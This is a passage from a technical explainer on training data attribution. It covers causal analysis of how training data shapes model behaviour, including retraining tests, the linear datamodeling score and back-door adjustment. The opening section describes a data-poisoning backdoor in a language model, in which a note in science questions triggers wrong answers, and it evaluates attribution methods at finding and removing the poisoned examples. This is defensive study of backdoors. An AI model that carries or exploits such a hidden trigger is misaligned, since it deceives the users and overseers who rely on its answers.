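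The team then used four gradient methods, with four behaviour surrogates, to find the poisoned examples. They graded the rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one, since a tenth of the examples were poisoned. TracIn scored 0.872 with the logit of the answer, 0.782 with its margin over the best competing answer, 0.481 with the loss on the whole response, and 0.104 with the loss on the explanation alone. Poisoning changed only the final answer, so the explanation held no sign of the backdoor.

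The question also has to reproduce the condition under which the behaviour occurs. When Li and colleagues used questions without the note, or asked about the correct answer instead of the wrong one, no surrogate scored above 0.309.

Li and colleagues removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again with the same seeds and settings, because finding the poisoned examples does not prove that they caused the behaviour. The table gives averages over three seeds.

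| Examples removed | Share of the poisoned examples removed | Wrong answers to triggered questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |
| Top 500 by TracIn, answer logit | 84% | 5.3% |
| Top 500 by TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5.1% |
| Top 500 by TracIn, whole response | 50% | 56% |
| Top 500 by representation similarity | 49% | 57% |
| Top 500 by TRAK, answer margin | 20% | 80% |
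| 500 random examples | 11% | 81% |
| All 500 examples with a harmless note | 0% | 81% |

The effects of the poisoned examples are clearly not additive. Removing a tenth of them changed nothing, and after three quarters were removed, the remaining 126 or so did no detectable harm. Adding up individual scores cannot describe this pattern, although ranking the examples can still identify a set worth removing.

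Some of the averages come from runs that differed widely, so the result from a single retrained model could have been misleading. For TracIn with the whole response, the standard deviation across the three seeds was 35 percentage points. A method called LESS, also with the whole response, removed only 11% of the poisoned examples, the same share as random removal. The rate of wrong answers still fell to 62% on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points, so the backdoor must have weakened greatly in at least one run.

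The best surrogate also depends on the method and the task. In a test where a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images had wrong labels, switching from loss to logit raised TracIn's score for finding those images from 0.349 to 0.602, but lowered the score of LiSSA, an influence-function method, from 0.535 to 0.421. Removing the 10% of images that TracIn ranked highest and retraining improved accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the logit and 1.1 when it used the loss. When Li and colleagues corrupted the explanations in the science questions instead of the answers, the surrogates that had worked best for answers did worse than the loss on the explanation.

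### The effect on one run and the average effect

The E in the definition covers two quantities that researchers often confuse. Suppose f(w, ξ) is the measurement after training with data weights w and random seed ξ. The single-run effect, f(w, ξ) − f(1, ξ), uses the same seed in both terms, so it describes the effect on one particular model, with its starting parameters and data order held fixed. The average effect is the mean of this difference over many seeds, and describes the training procedure.

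Suppose removing a document lowers a model's rate of flattery by 4 percentage points with half of all random seeds and raises it by 4 points with the other half. The average effect is zero, although the removal changes the rate in every run. A developer planning the next training run needs the average effect, because nobody knows yet how that run's randomness will turn out. An investigator explaining the behaviour of a released model needs the effect in the single run that produced it.

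Ilyas and Engstrom show what this means for prediction. Let f̂(w) be a prediction that takes no account of the seed. Its expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²].

The first part is the reducible error, which is zero when the prediction equals the average output. The second is the irreducible error, the variance between runs on the same data. If outputs have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds and a prediction misses their average by 1 point, the expected squared error is 1² + 2² = 5, and a better attribution method can bring it no lower than 4.

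The second part is irreducible only when the seed can vary. If the developer fixes the starting parameters, the data order and every other source of randomness, each w leads to exactly one output and the variance is zero. A perfect prediction is then possible in principle. This is the aim of the method MAGIC, which traces the effect of a weight change through a single run. Averaging correct single-run predictions over all seeds would give the average effect, but the single-run effects can't be recovered from the average, as the flattery example shows.

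Measuring a small average effect by retraining takes many runs. Suppose the effect of removing one document is a tenth of the standard deviation across seeds. With R independent runs on each dataset, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/R) times that standard deviation. For the effect to be twice its standard error, R must be 800, so the experiment takes 1,600 runs. Using the same seeds for both datasets helps to the extent that paired runs stay similar, but they may diverge if the removal shifts the remaining examples into different batches.

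The average can also miss an important effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) define influence as a difference between two distributions of outputs, one from training with the example and one from training without it. In a small regression problem, they looked at the predictions for one test input. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted it only modestly, but made predictions vary far more between runs. If the output were a rate of dangerous behaviour, a developer would want to know about the second point too, because removing it makes the result of the next run harder to predict.

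Randomness affects the estimates as well as the models. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn vary considerably with the random seed and data order. A ranking based on a single trained model may therefore be too unstable to estimate the average effect, and too inexact to estimate the effect on that particular model.

### The linear datamodeling score

Measuring the effect of every example takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test attribution methods on large random subsets, where the changes are easier to detect. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this purpose.

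1. Use the attribution method to give each training example i a score τ_i.
2. Draw M random subsets of the training set, all of the same size. Half of the data is a common choice.
3. Predict the output for each subset S_j by adding up the scores of the examples it contains: g(S_j) = Σ τ_i over i in S_j.
4. Train a new model on each subset and measure its output on the question. To reduce noise, train several models with different seeds and average their outputs.
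5. Rank the subsets by predicted output and again by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks. This is Spearman's rank correlation.

The final LDS is the average over many questions. A score of 1 means the method ordered the subsets correctly for every question, and a score of 0 means its predicted order was, on average, uncorrelated with the correct one.

Because the LDS uses only ranks, a method can score well even if it gets the size of every effect wrong. Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to fit on the same graph as the true losses. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a method can predict whether removing a dataset would reduce a behaviour by 1% or by 50%.

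### How training noise lowers the score

In the standard definition, the LDS compares predictions with the average output, over all seeds, of models trained on each subset. Evaluators can train only a few models per subset, so they compare the predictions with a noisy estimate of that average. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) calculates how much this noise lowers the score.

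Let σ_F² be the variance of the true average outputs between subsets, which is the signal that a method tries to predict. Let σ_ε² be the variance between seeds on the same subset, and λ = σ_ε²/σ_F² the noise-to-signal ratio. If evaluators average R seeds per subset, the variance of the measured outputs is σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. The noise comes from independent seeds, so it does not change the covariance between outputs and predictions. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and only one of these has grown. Therefore

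observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Vary and colleagues estimated λ on three tasks, using subsets with half of the training data. The median λ was 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI (a test of whether a sentence answers a question), and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles). These values give the following ratios of observed to true correlation.

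| Task | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.475 | 0.770 | 0.924 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.917 | 0.982 | 0.995 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.848 | 0.963 | 0.990 |

On CIFAR-10, the square root of 1 + 3.43 is about 2.1, so an evaluation with one seed shows slightly less than half of the true correlation. A perfect predictor of average outputs would score only about 0.47 with one seed and about 0.77 with five. Training on more subsets does not help, because the noise is present in all of them.

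Retraining noise reduces the scores of all methods tested on the same retrained models equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking on a given question. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable, since 0.4 on CIFAR-10 with one seed is a much stronger result than 0.4 on QNLI. Noise also doesn't explain every low score. Vary and colleagues' version of EK-FAC reached 0.464 on WikiText-2 with five seeds, and correcting for noise raises this only to about 0.48.

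The formula is exact for ordinary correlation. To apply it to rank correlation, Vary and colleagues assumed that predictions and outputs roughly follow a joint normal distribution. The conversion was accurate to within 0.006 on average across 220 combinations of task, method and number of seeds, even though outputs on two tasks were somewhat non-normal.

Evaluators can correct for the noise by training at least two models on each subset. They estimate σ_ε² from the variance between models trained on the same subset, then subtract it from the total variance. With this correction, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed score using two to five times fewer retrained models. The advantage grows with the accuracy required, because under their error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many models with simple averaging and about four times as many with the correction.

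Using few subsets also distorts the score. Spearman's correlation has a bias that shrinks with more subsets, but averaging over more questions does not remove it. After Vary and colleagues corrected for this bias, 32 subsets on CIFAR-10 gave the same accuracy as 96 without the correction. To check this, they trained 40 models on each of 300 subsets for CIFAR-10 alone, which would be infeasible with a large language model.

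The noise ratio λ also depends on how much data the evaluators remove. If the effects of individual examples are additive, the signal variance is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the share of the data in each subset. This product falls from 0.25 when α is one half to 0.0099 when each subset leaves out 1%. If the noise stays the same, λ on CIFAR-10 rises from 3.43 to about 87, and the correlation measured with one seed is only about a tenth of the true one. Small removals, which are closest to the changes people usually ask about, are the hardest to check with freely varying seeds.

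### Random subsets and targeted removals

Someone who uses attribution to change a behaviour removes the examples with the highest scores, rather than random data. A method with a high LDS can still fail to find examples whose removal changes the behaviour.

Suppose that 1,000 training examples each raise or lower an output by 1, that ten more each raise it by 5, and that the effects add up. A method scores the 1,000 correctly but gives the other ten a score of zero. In random halves of the data, the 1,000 examples account for about 80% of the variance in the output, so the correlation between predicted and actual outputs is about 0.89, which would be an excellent LDS. Yet removing the method's ten highest-scoring examples lowers the output by only 10, while removing the ten with the largest effects would lower it by 50.

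Random subsets also seldom contain the combinations of examples whose interactions matter. With the ten copies of one fact, a random half of the data excludes all ten about once in 1,024 draws, so an evaluation with 100 subsets will probably not test what happens when a developer finds and deletes every copy.

Predictions that add up individual scores can fail even when the right combinations do occur. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which groups of training data are arranged in pairs, and a model succeeds only if its data includes at least one group from each pair. With two pairs, A with B and C with D, each group gets a Shapley value of 1/4 by symmetry, so the predicted output for any two groups is 1/2. Although these values divide the credit fairly, their sums do not distinguish A and C, which succeed together, from A and B, which fail.

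Evidence from simpler models is somewhat encouraging. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) looked for groups of training points that would make influence functions fail. Removing random points should hardly change a model, so they chose groups of similar or highly influential points, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They then retrained logistic regression models on five datasets without each group. Influence functions usually underestimated the effects, sometimes badly, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases without this strong correlation, so it depends on properties of real datasets that nobody has fully explained. The result also may not extend to deep networks, which lack the single best solution that logistic regression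 has.

A high correlation across many groups can also hide errors about the most extreme ones. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that this happens even in linear regression. Each data point has a leverage h between 0 and 1. Points with unusual inputs have high leverage and can pull the fitted line toward themselves. The true effect of removing a point is 1/(1 − h) times the influence-function estimate. Most points have low leverage, so the estimates correlate well with the true effects, but the estimate for a high-leverage point may be far too low.

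Correct scores for single points do not solve the problem either. If a dataset contains c identical copies of a point, Hu and colleagues show that the effect of removing all of them, divided by the effect of removing one, is

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch).

With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09 each, this is 9.1/0.1, or 91. Removing one copy has little effect on the line because the other nine remain. Points can also cancel out, so that removing the two with the largest individual effects changes the prediction less than removing one of them alone. Hu and colleagues got better results by removing one point, recalculating all the scores and then choosing the next. This captures some of the interactions but takes more computation. They also question the use of additive measures such as the LDS for finding influential sets.

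Some researchers therefore test targeted removal separately. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes both kinds of test on GPT-2. It computes the LDS from 100 random halves of the data. For targeted removal, it ranks the blocks of training text, removes the top 50 to 300 and retrains with several seeds, using random removals of the same size as a control.

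Beating random removal in a targeted test is weak evidence that an attribution method has captured what happened in training, so the test needs a more demanding comparison. Zhang and colleagues removed the examples that most supported a correct prediction, retrained a small network and checked whether the prediction became wrong. Every attribution method they tested did better than random removal, including methods that computed their scores from untrained networks.

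### Judging attribution by its use

Matlin and colleagues would instead judge attribution by whether it helps developers choose pre-training data. They argue that a document's past contribution is a poor guide to its future value. A text that helped a model learn to count may be worthless once the model can count, and a text that contributed nothing early on may become useful after the model has learned what the text presupposes. A ranking of documents also applies only to the training run that produced it. But if attribution reveals a property that makes documents useful, developers can look for that property in new data without recomputing attribution scores.

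Their main example comes from Coalson and colleagues' work on toxic language in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on one measure of general language ability and 13% worse on another. The document scores reflected both toxic passages and common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then suppressed selected tokens during training instead of deleting whole documents, which reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten in models of up to 1 billion parameters while keeping their fluency within normal bounds.

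Matlin and colleagues propose a test of their view. Researchers would use attribution to find a rule for selecting data, apply the rule to a new body of text, and compare the results with those of selection methods that need less computation. Every method would have the same total computation budget, which would include any computation used to find the rule. If the rules found by attribution did not give better results, the view would be wrong. Their paper reports no experiments of its own, so the view still lacks this evidence.

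Park and colleagues had already cautioned that results on a practical task, such as finding wrong labels, may depend too much on the details of the task to allow comparisons between settings. They accept that success on such a task can still be a useful sign that an attribution method works. In the proposed pre-training test, a method could estimate every effect correctly and still perform worse than a filter that takes little compute, because the filter happened to find good data. A method could also win with inaccurate estimates if they led someone to a good idea.

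Matlin and colleagues accept part of this. They say a trial may fail because the idea about the data was wrong or because the estimate of influence was poor, and they recommend retraining small models to tell which. They also separate the question of which data contributed to a behaviour from that of which data to use next, with different evidence for each. Their standard suits developers choosing data for a future model, but not an investigator who wants to know why a finished model misbehaves, since finding better data for the next model would not explain the misbehaviour.

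The toxicity study measured an interventional effect by retraining without the top documents, and found it to be small. It also measured general language ability and found that the larger removal hurt it too much to be worthwhile, which toxicity scores alone could not have shown.

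## The training run drawn as a causal graph

Retraining measures the effect of a data change by making the change. In medicine and economics, researchers often use causal graphs and existing records to estimate the effect of a change that nobody can make. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues applied this approach to training data in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) to avoid retraining. If it worked for attribution generally, researchers could use a training log and a causal graph in place of many expensive retraining runs.

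### Structural causal models and interventions

A causal graph is a picture of a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model by four parts: background variables whose values come from outside the model, variables that the model explains, a function for each explained variable that computes it from some of the other variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The graph has an arrow to each explained variable from every input to its function. A missing arrow is therefore an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another.

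Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, uses a disease X and its symptom Y as an example:

x = u_X

y = βx + u_Y

The terms u_X and u_Y stand for everything else that affects the disease and the symptom. The second equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u_Y)/β, but as a causal equation it means only that the right side determines the left. An intervention, written with the do-operator, replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Curing the disease is do(X = 0), which changes the symptom. Suppressing the symptom with a painkiller is do(Y = 0), which replaces the second equation with y = 0 and doesn't affect the disease. The correlation between X and Y is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish these two cases.

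Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining, and prove that data from one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels undetermined. An association score is about seeing, the average effect of removing a document is about doing, and the single-run effect is about imagining, since it concerns what an existing model would have been like with different data. An analyst who has only observed past runs must therefore add causal assumptions to get an interventional effect, and can state them in a graph.

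### Back-door adjustment and do-calculus

A confounder of a treatment X and an outcome Y creates a path between them that begins with an arrow into X. Pearl calls this a back-door path. His back-door criterion says that a set of variables C is enough to remove confounding if it meets two conditions:

1. No variable in C is a descendant of X, meaning that X does not affect it, directly or indirectly.
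2. C blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

Holding a common cause fixed blocks the path through it. A collider is a variable that two arrows on the path point to. A path through a collider is already blocked, but holding the collider or one of its descendants fixed can open it.

If C meets both conditions, the adjustment formula gives the effect of the intervention:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) P(c), summed over the values c of C.

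The analyst compares cases that have the same c, then averages the results, weighting each c by how common it is in the whole population. The raw rate P(y | x) averages the same numbers but weights each c by P(c | x), which is how common it is among the cases that received x, and confounding changes the answer through these weights.

When the analyst cannot measure any set that meets the criterion, Pearl's do-calculus may still give a formula for the effect. It has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator, each valid under conditions that the analyst checks on the graph. The first adds or drops an observation, the second exchanges an intervention for an observation, and the third adds or drops an intervention. The goal is a formula with no do-operator, because every term can then be estimated from existing records. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang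 and Valtorta, 2012) proves that if a causal effect is identifiable from the graph and observational data, some sequence of these rules will produce such a formula. When no sequence works, the analyst needs an experiment or further assumptions.

### The graph of one run

Suppose that the developer fixes the training data before the run. Let ξ be the random seed, w the data weights, s_t the parameters and optimiser state at step t, and y the measured behaviour. The structural equations are then

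order = h(ξ)

s_0 = g(ξ)

s_(t+1) = update(s_t, w, order), for each step t

y = measure(s_T), where T is the last step.

In the graph, arrows run from the seed to the data order and the starting state. Arrows run to each later state from the data weights, the data order and the previous state, and from the last state to the behaviour. When a model helps generate its own training data, arrows also run from its states to the later data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) connects this case to causal inference about sequences of interventions.

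The state s_t must include the optimiser state, because earlier gradients affect later updates through it. When s_t is complete, events before step t affect the rest of the run only through s_t, the weights and the order, so a replay can start from a full checkpoint.

No arrow enters w, because the developer chose the data weights without looking at the seed. This graph therefore has no back-door path that could confound the effect of w on the behaviour y, and the do-calculus gives P(y | do(w)) = P(y | w). The effect of choosing weights w is how models behave when trained with those weights. The analyst still has to estimate P(y | w) for weights the developer never used.

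### Known equations and the cost of solving them

Scientists who use causal graphs usually don't know the functions in their models. Bareinboim and colleagues note that someone who did know them could compute or simulate the answer to any causal question. Training is a rare exception, because engineers wrote the functions as code. A full record of the run is therefore enough to determine the effect of removing document i. The analyst sets w_i to 0, keeps the seed, and computes s_1, s_2 and so on up to s_T.

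But this calculation is the replay that Abdullah X carried out, and it takes about as much compute as training because each update needs the state before it. The graph contains no formula for skipping steps. It shows only which quantities enter each update, which was already clear from the code.

The record must also cover hardware noise. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) kept the starting state and data order of its OLMo 2 models fixed, but hardware noise still made repeated runs differ. In a structural causal model, this noise is another background variable. If nobody recorded or controlled it, the record may determine the distribution of f(w) but not the value f(w) would have taken in the original run.

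### One run contains only one value of each weight

Adjustment replaces an experiment with data in which the treatment already varied. A doctor can compare treated and untreated patients of the same age because the records contain both. In a single training run, every example has weight 1. The adjustment formula requires the rate of misbehaviour among runs with w_i = 0, but there are no such runs. Extra checkpoints would not help, because they come from the same run.

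An analyst can get some variation by treating each document, instead of each run, as a case. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that compare documents in the training set with documents held out of it, using the model's loss on each document as the outcome. These designs can be used to estimate how much training on a document lowers the loss on that document, on average, but not how much a document contributes to flattery, because the run produces only one rate of flattery for all the documents together.

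Answering even the question about loss requires two assumptions. The first is that the two groups of documents are comparable, which fails if, say, developers removed duplicates from only one group. Difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time, replaces this with the weaker assumption that the groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The second assumption, which statisticians call no interference, is that training on one document doesn't affect the outcome for another. König and colleagues point out that all the documents in a run share parameters, so this assumption is doubtful. If a developer holds out one of ten copies of a document, the model's loss on the held-out copy will still be low because it trained on the other nine, and the estimated effect of training on the document will be close to zero.

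### Derivatives and smoothness

Gradient methods don't need variation in the weights. They calculate how the behaviour would respond to a tiny change in one weight and extrapolate from there. Write f(v) for the behaviour when one document has weight v and every other weight is 1. The estimate of the behaviour after removal is

f(0) ≈ f(1) − f′(1),

where f′(1) is the derivative at the normal weight. This is accurate if f is close to a straight line between 0 and 1. A causal graph cannot justify that assumption, because it shows which variables enter each function and leaves the shape of the function open.

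Two training procedures with the same causal graph can respond differently to data removal. For example, the behaviour might be f(v) = v in one and f(v) = v² − v + 1 in the other. Both functions equal 1 and have slope 1 at v = 1, so a gradient method predicts that removal, which sets v to 0, will lower the behaviour from 1 to 0 in both cases. That is correct for the first procedure, but in the second the behaviour is still 1 after removal.

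Real training can be very sensitive to small changes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared pairs of image classifiers that were identical except for a slight change to one parameter at the start of training. After short training runs, the classifiers in each pair disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions. Pairs with entirely different random seeds disagreed only slightly more, on about 8.5%. Disagreement was smaller when the change came later in training.

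This experiment changed a parameter rather than a data weight, but reweighting an early example also shifts the parameters slightly at an early step. A derivative may therefore describe the response to an extremely small change in weight but poorly predict the effect of removing the example. An average over many predictions or seeds may respond more smoothly than a single prediction. Experiments are needed to determine whether the response is smooth enough for a given method.

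### A table of 200 runs

With many runs, the data can vary between runs, which makes adjustment possible. Suppose a company has trained 200 models. Some were trained on data from an online forum, and some of the 200 misbehaved. Each model used one of two recipes, which cover choices such as the learning rate and the rest of the data.

| Recipe | Forum data | Runs | Runs that misbehaved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
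| A | Yes | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| A | No | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| B | Yes | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| B | No | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Overall, 50 of the 100 models with forum data misbehaved, compared with 20 of the 100 without it. The raw rates of 50% and 20% suggest that the forum data is harmful. But recipe A made models more likely to misbehave and was also more likely to include the forum data, so the recipe is a confounder. Each recipe accounts for half of the runs, so the adjusted rate is

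0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

both with and without the forum data. If the recipe is the only confounder, the forum data had no average effect, and the whole difference of 30 percentage points came from the recipe.

#### If nobody logged the recipe

Without the recipe column, the records give only the raw rates, which do not identify the effect of the forum data. The rates fit the account above, in which the forum data does nothing. They fit equally well if the company used one recipe throughout and assigned forum data at random, in which case the data raised the rate by 30 points.

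The 200 runs do set some limits on the effect. Among the 100 runs with forum data, 50 misbehaved. If the other 100 had also included it, anywhere from none to all of them might have misbehaved, so the rate for all 200 would lie between 25% and 75%. By the same reasoning, the rate without forum data would lie between 10% and 60%. The effect of including forum data could therefore be anywhere from −35 to +65 percentage points. Pearl points out that larger samples do not narrow such a range, because it comes from ignorance about the process rather than a shortage of cases.

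The do-calculus can sometimes allow an analyst to estimate an effect despite an unlogged confounder by using an intermediate variable. Suppose the forum data affects misbehaviour only by making the model more hostile halfway through training, and someone measured that hostility. The analyst could estimate the effect of forum data on hostility, then the effect of hostility on misbehaviour, and combine the two. This works only if the recipe affects hostility solely through the forum data. That is hard to believe in training, since a different learning rate or a different set of other documents would also change the model by the halfway point.

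König and colleagues note that developers often do not disclose their pre-training data, even for models that anyone can download. In their example, newer model families need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but developers have also increasingly chosen data that resembles the benchmarks. Both changes happened over the same years, so release date is linked to each of them. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) examines how data composition and design relate to performance in most major open models from 2019 to 2024, and appropriately describes decisions as "associated with" better results.

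An analyst who records every likely confounder may still have missed one. The analyst needs what König and colleagues call exchangeability, which means that within each recipe, the runs with and without forum data are otherwise comparable. The analyst cannot test this with observational data alone. If the company instead decided by coin toss whether to include the forum data in each run, no arrow would enter that choice, and the raw comparison would be valid even with no record of the recipe.

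#### Missing combinations and interactions

Adjustment also needs runs for every combination of choices. If recipe A had always included the forum data and recipe B never had, the table would contain 100 runs with a rate of 60% and 100 with a rate of 10%. The formula would require the rate for recipe A without forum data, which no run would provide. Twenty separate yes-or-no choices about data give 1,048,576 combinations, so 200 runs cover almost none of them. An analyst can fill the gaps with a statistical model, but the estimates then depend on assumptions about how the effects of the choices combine.

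The forum data might, for example, cause misbehaviour only in models that also train on role-play transcripts. If it raises the misbehaviour rate by 40 points in those models and has no effect in the others, and half of the runs include the transcripts, the average effect is 20 points. That average may be correct for the 200 runs as a group, but it is wrong for both kinds of run. The next model will either train on the transcripts or not, so the developer needs an estimate that takes the interaction into account.

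König and colleagues describe a related trade-off. Pooling models from different families gives an analyst more cases, but the same data may affect each family differently, and the pooled estimate averages over those differences. Estimating a separate effect for each family requires more runs per family, and few large models are fully documented.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) proposes treating the proportions of different data sources as treatments, the sources and training context as variables to adjust for, and the model's performance as the outcome. Developers could then predict performance for new mixtures without retraining on each one. They would still need completed runs with enough different mixtures, and the prediction model would have to represent interactions. The savings would come from reusing those runs to answer many questions.

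### Later checkpoints, missing logs and fixed seeds

Causal graphs prevent some mistakes in analysing existing runs, though they cannot supply missing ones. Suppose the company had used one recipe for all 200 runs and assigned the forum data at random. In the table, "recipe A" becomes "hostile at the halfway checkpoint" and "recipe B" becomes "not hostile at the halfway checkpoint", while the numbers stay the same. Forum data now raises the share of models that are hostile at the halfway checkpoint from 20% to 80%, and the hostile models misbehave more often.

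In this version the raw difference of 30 points is the true effect. Adjusting for hostility would again give 35% for both groups, but it would block the path through which the forum data causes misbehaviour. The back-door criterion rules out this adjustment because the halfway checkpoint is a descendant of the data choice. The table is consistent with both versions, so an analyst who adjusts for every logged variable will get one of them wrong.

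Selecting runs by their outcome causes a different error. Suppose a company trains 100 models with forum data and 100 without it, and 20 in each group misbehave in testing because the data has no effect on misbehaviour. All the models trained with forum data score well enough on a benchmark to be released, and none of the others do. The company keeps logs only for models that were released or that misbehaved. The logs therefore cover 100 models trained with forum data, of which 20 misbehaved, and 20 trained without it, all of which misbehaved, so forum data appears to prevent misbehaviour.

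In the graph, forum data and misbehaviour both have arrows into whether the company kept the log, so this variable is a collider. Studying only the surviving logs holds it fixed. Pearl calls this general pattern Berkson's paradox and illustrates it with two coins that land independently. If someone reports that at least one landed tails, learning that the first landed heads tells us the second landed tails. Analysts who collect only notorious models, or only successful ones, risk the same error.

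Structural causal models also explain why a single-run counterfactual keeps the seed fixed. Pearl defines what would have happened in a particular case by changing the treatment's equation while keeping that case's background variables fixed. Suppose β = 2 in his disease example and a patient has x = 1 and y = 5. Then u_Y must be 3, so without the disease this patient's symptom would have been 3. If u_Y averages zero across the population, curing everyone would give an average symptom of 0, which correctly answers a question about the population but not one about this patient.

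In a training run, the background variables are the seed and any other source of randomness. If an analyst removes a document and also draws a new seed, the difference between the two models reflects both changes. Retraining with the original seed, as Li and colleagues did in their removal test, avoids this. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends reporting the differences between runs that share a seed, even when the estimand is an average over seeds.

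Fixing only part of the randomness may barely reduce the variation between runs. In the experiments on image classifiers, changing the starting parameters while keeping the data order and the random image alterations the same gave a standard deviation of 0.158% between runs, compared with 0.160% when all three changed. The graph also has separate variables for weights and order, which shows that repacking the batches after a removal intervenes on both.

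### Word counts and factual predictions

Elazar and colleagues used variation across facts within trained models, instead of variation across training runs. They studied models that fill in a missing word and asked whether the models' answers depend on shallow statistics of the training text. For example, Chicago is the place that occurs most often alongside Barack Obama in that text, so a model that ignores the word "born" might complete "Barack Obama was born in ..." with "Chicago".

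One study tested three possible influences on a model's answer: whether the exact sentence occurs in the training data, whether the answer is the one that occurs most often with the sentence pattern, and whether it is the one that occurs most often with the subject. In the study's causal graph, facts about the world affect how often a subject and an answer occur together. That frequency, the facts and the patterns affect which sentences people write, and those sentences make up the model's training data. The prediction depends on the model and the prompt, and the prompt depends on the pattern and the fact.

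The back-door criterion then determined what to adjust for. For exact sentences, they adjusted for the pattern, the truth of the fact, and how often the subject and answer occur together. For patterns, they adjusted for whether the full sentence occurs in the data. For subjects, they adjusted for the number of joint occurrences, grouped into five ranges.

Each case combined a subject, a relation, an answer and a pattern. To measure the influence of the subject, for example, they paired a subject with the answer it appeared with most often as the treated case, and kept the same subject and pattern but used the next most frequent answer as the control. The effect was the difference in how often the model predicted each case's answer. They also wrote 194 patterns with altered meanings, such as "is not located in" for "is located in", to test whether the models ignored the relation.

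They applied the method to 32 models trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Model | Exact sentence | Most frequent with the pattern | Most frequent with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| Average of 25 MultiBERTs | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| Range of four ALBERT models | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
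| RoBERTa-base, trained by Elazar and colleagues | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

The MultiBERTs were trained on the same data with different starting parameters and data orders. Their results had standard deviations of only 0.58 to 1.18 points, so the estimates depend little on the random seed. The estimates varied much more between relations. The average effect of an answer being the one that appears most often with the subject was 57.7 points for questions about manufacturers and almost zero for questions about occupations.

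Elazar and colleagues also ran the analysis on untrained models with random parameters. The estimates for subjects were between −0.12 and 0.48, far below those for trained models. The estimates for patterns ranged from −3.52 to 3.58, so an untrained model can produce an estimate as large as the 3.10 for the smallest ALBERT model. A hypothetical model that always answered correctly would score only 0.23 for subjects, so correct answers alone do not explain the trained models' estimates for subjects.

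These checks show that the pattern comes from training, but not that the counts themselves cause it. Elazar and colleagues say their method relies on the strong, untestable assumption that their data include every variable that affects both the counts and the predictions. They did not estimate how much a hidden confounder could change the results, and left that sensitivity analysis for later work. One plausible confounder is how common the answer is in the training text overall, since a common place name will occur alongside many subjects and may also be a model's default guess.

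Another weakness is that the five ranges are coarse. Paris appears in the text with France 31,535 times and with Germany 3,042 times, but both counts fall in the top range of more than 1,000, so the adjustment treats them as equal. The method also has the interference problem that König and colleagues describe, because all the facts share one set of parameters.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the estimand is the average effect of a text statistic across many facts. A developer could make Washington occur with Obama more often than Chicago does by deleting, adding or rewriting sentences, and each method might affect the model differently. The estimates do not show which documents to remove or what would happen after removing them.

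Nadkarni and colleagues later tested the influence of joint occurrences by retraining. They chose facts that OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had just learned at a given checkpoint, and went back to the previous checkpoint. They then replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which made up between 0.5% and 4.7% of the data between the two checkpoints, and trained again. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Moving such documents earlier in training made models learn the facts sooner.

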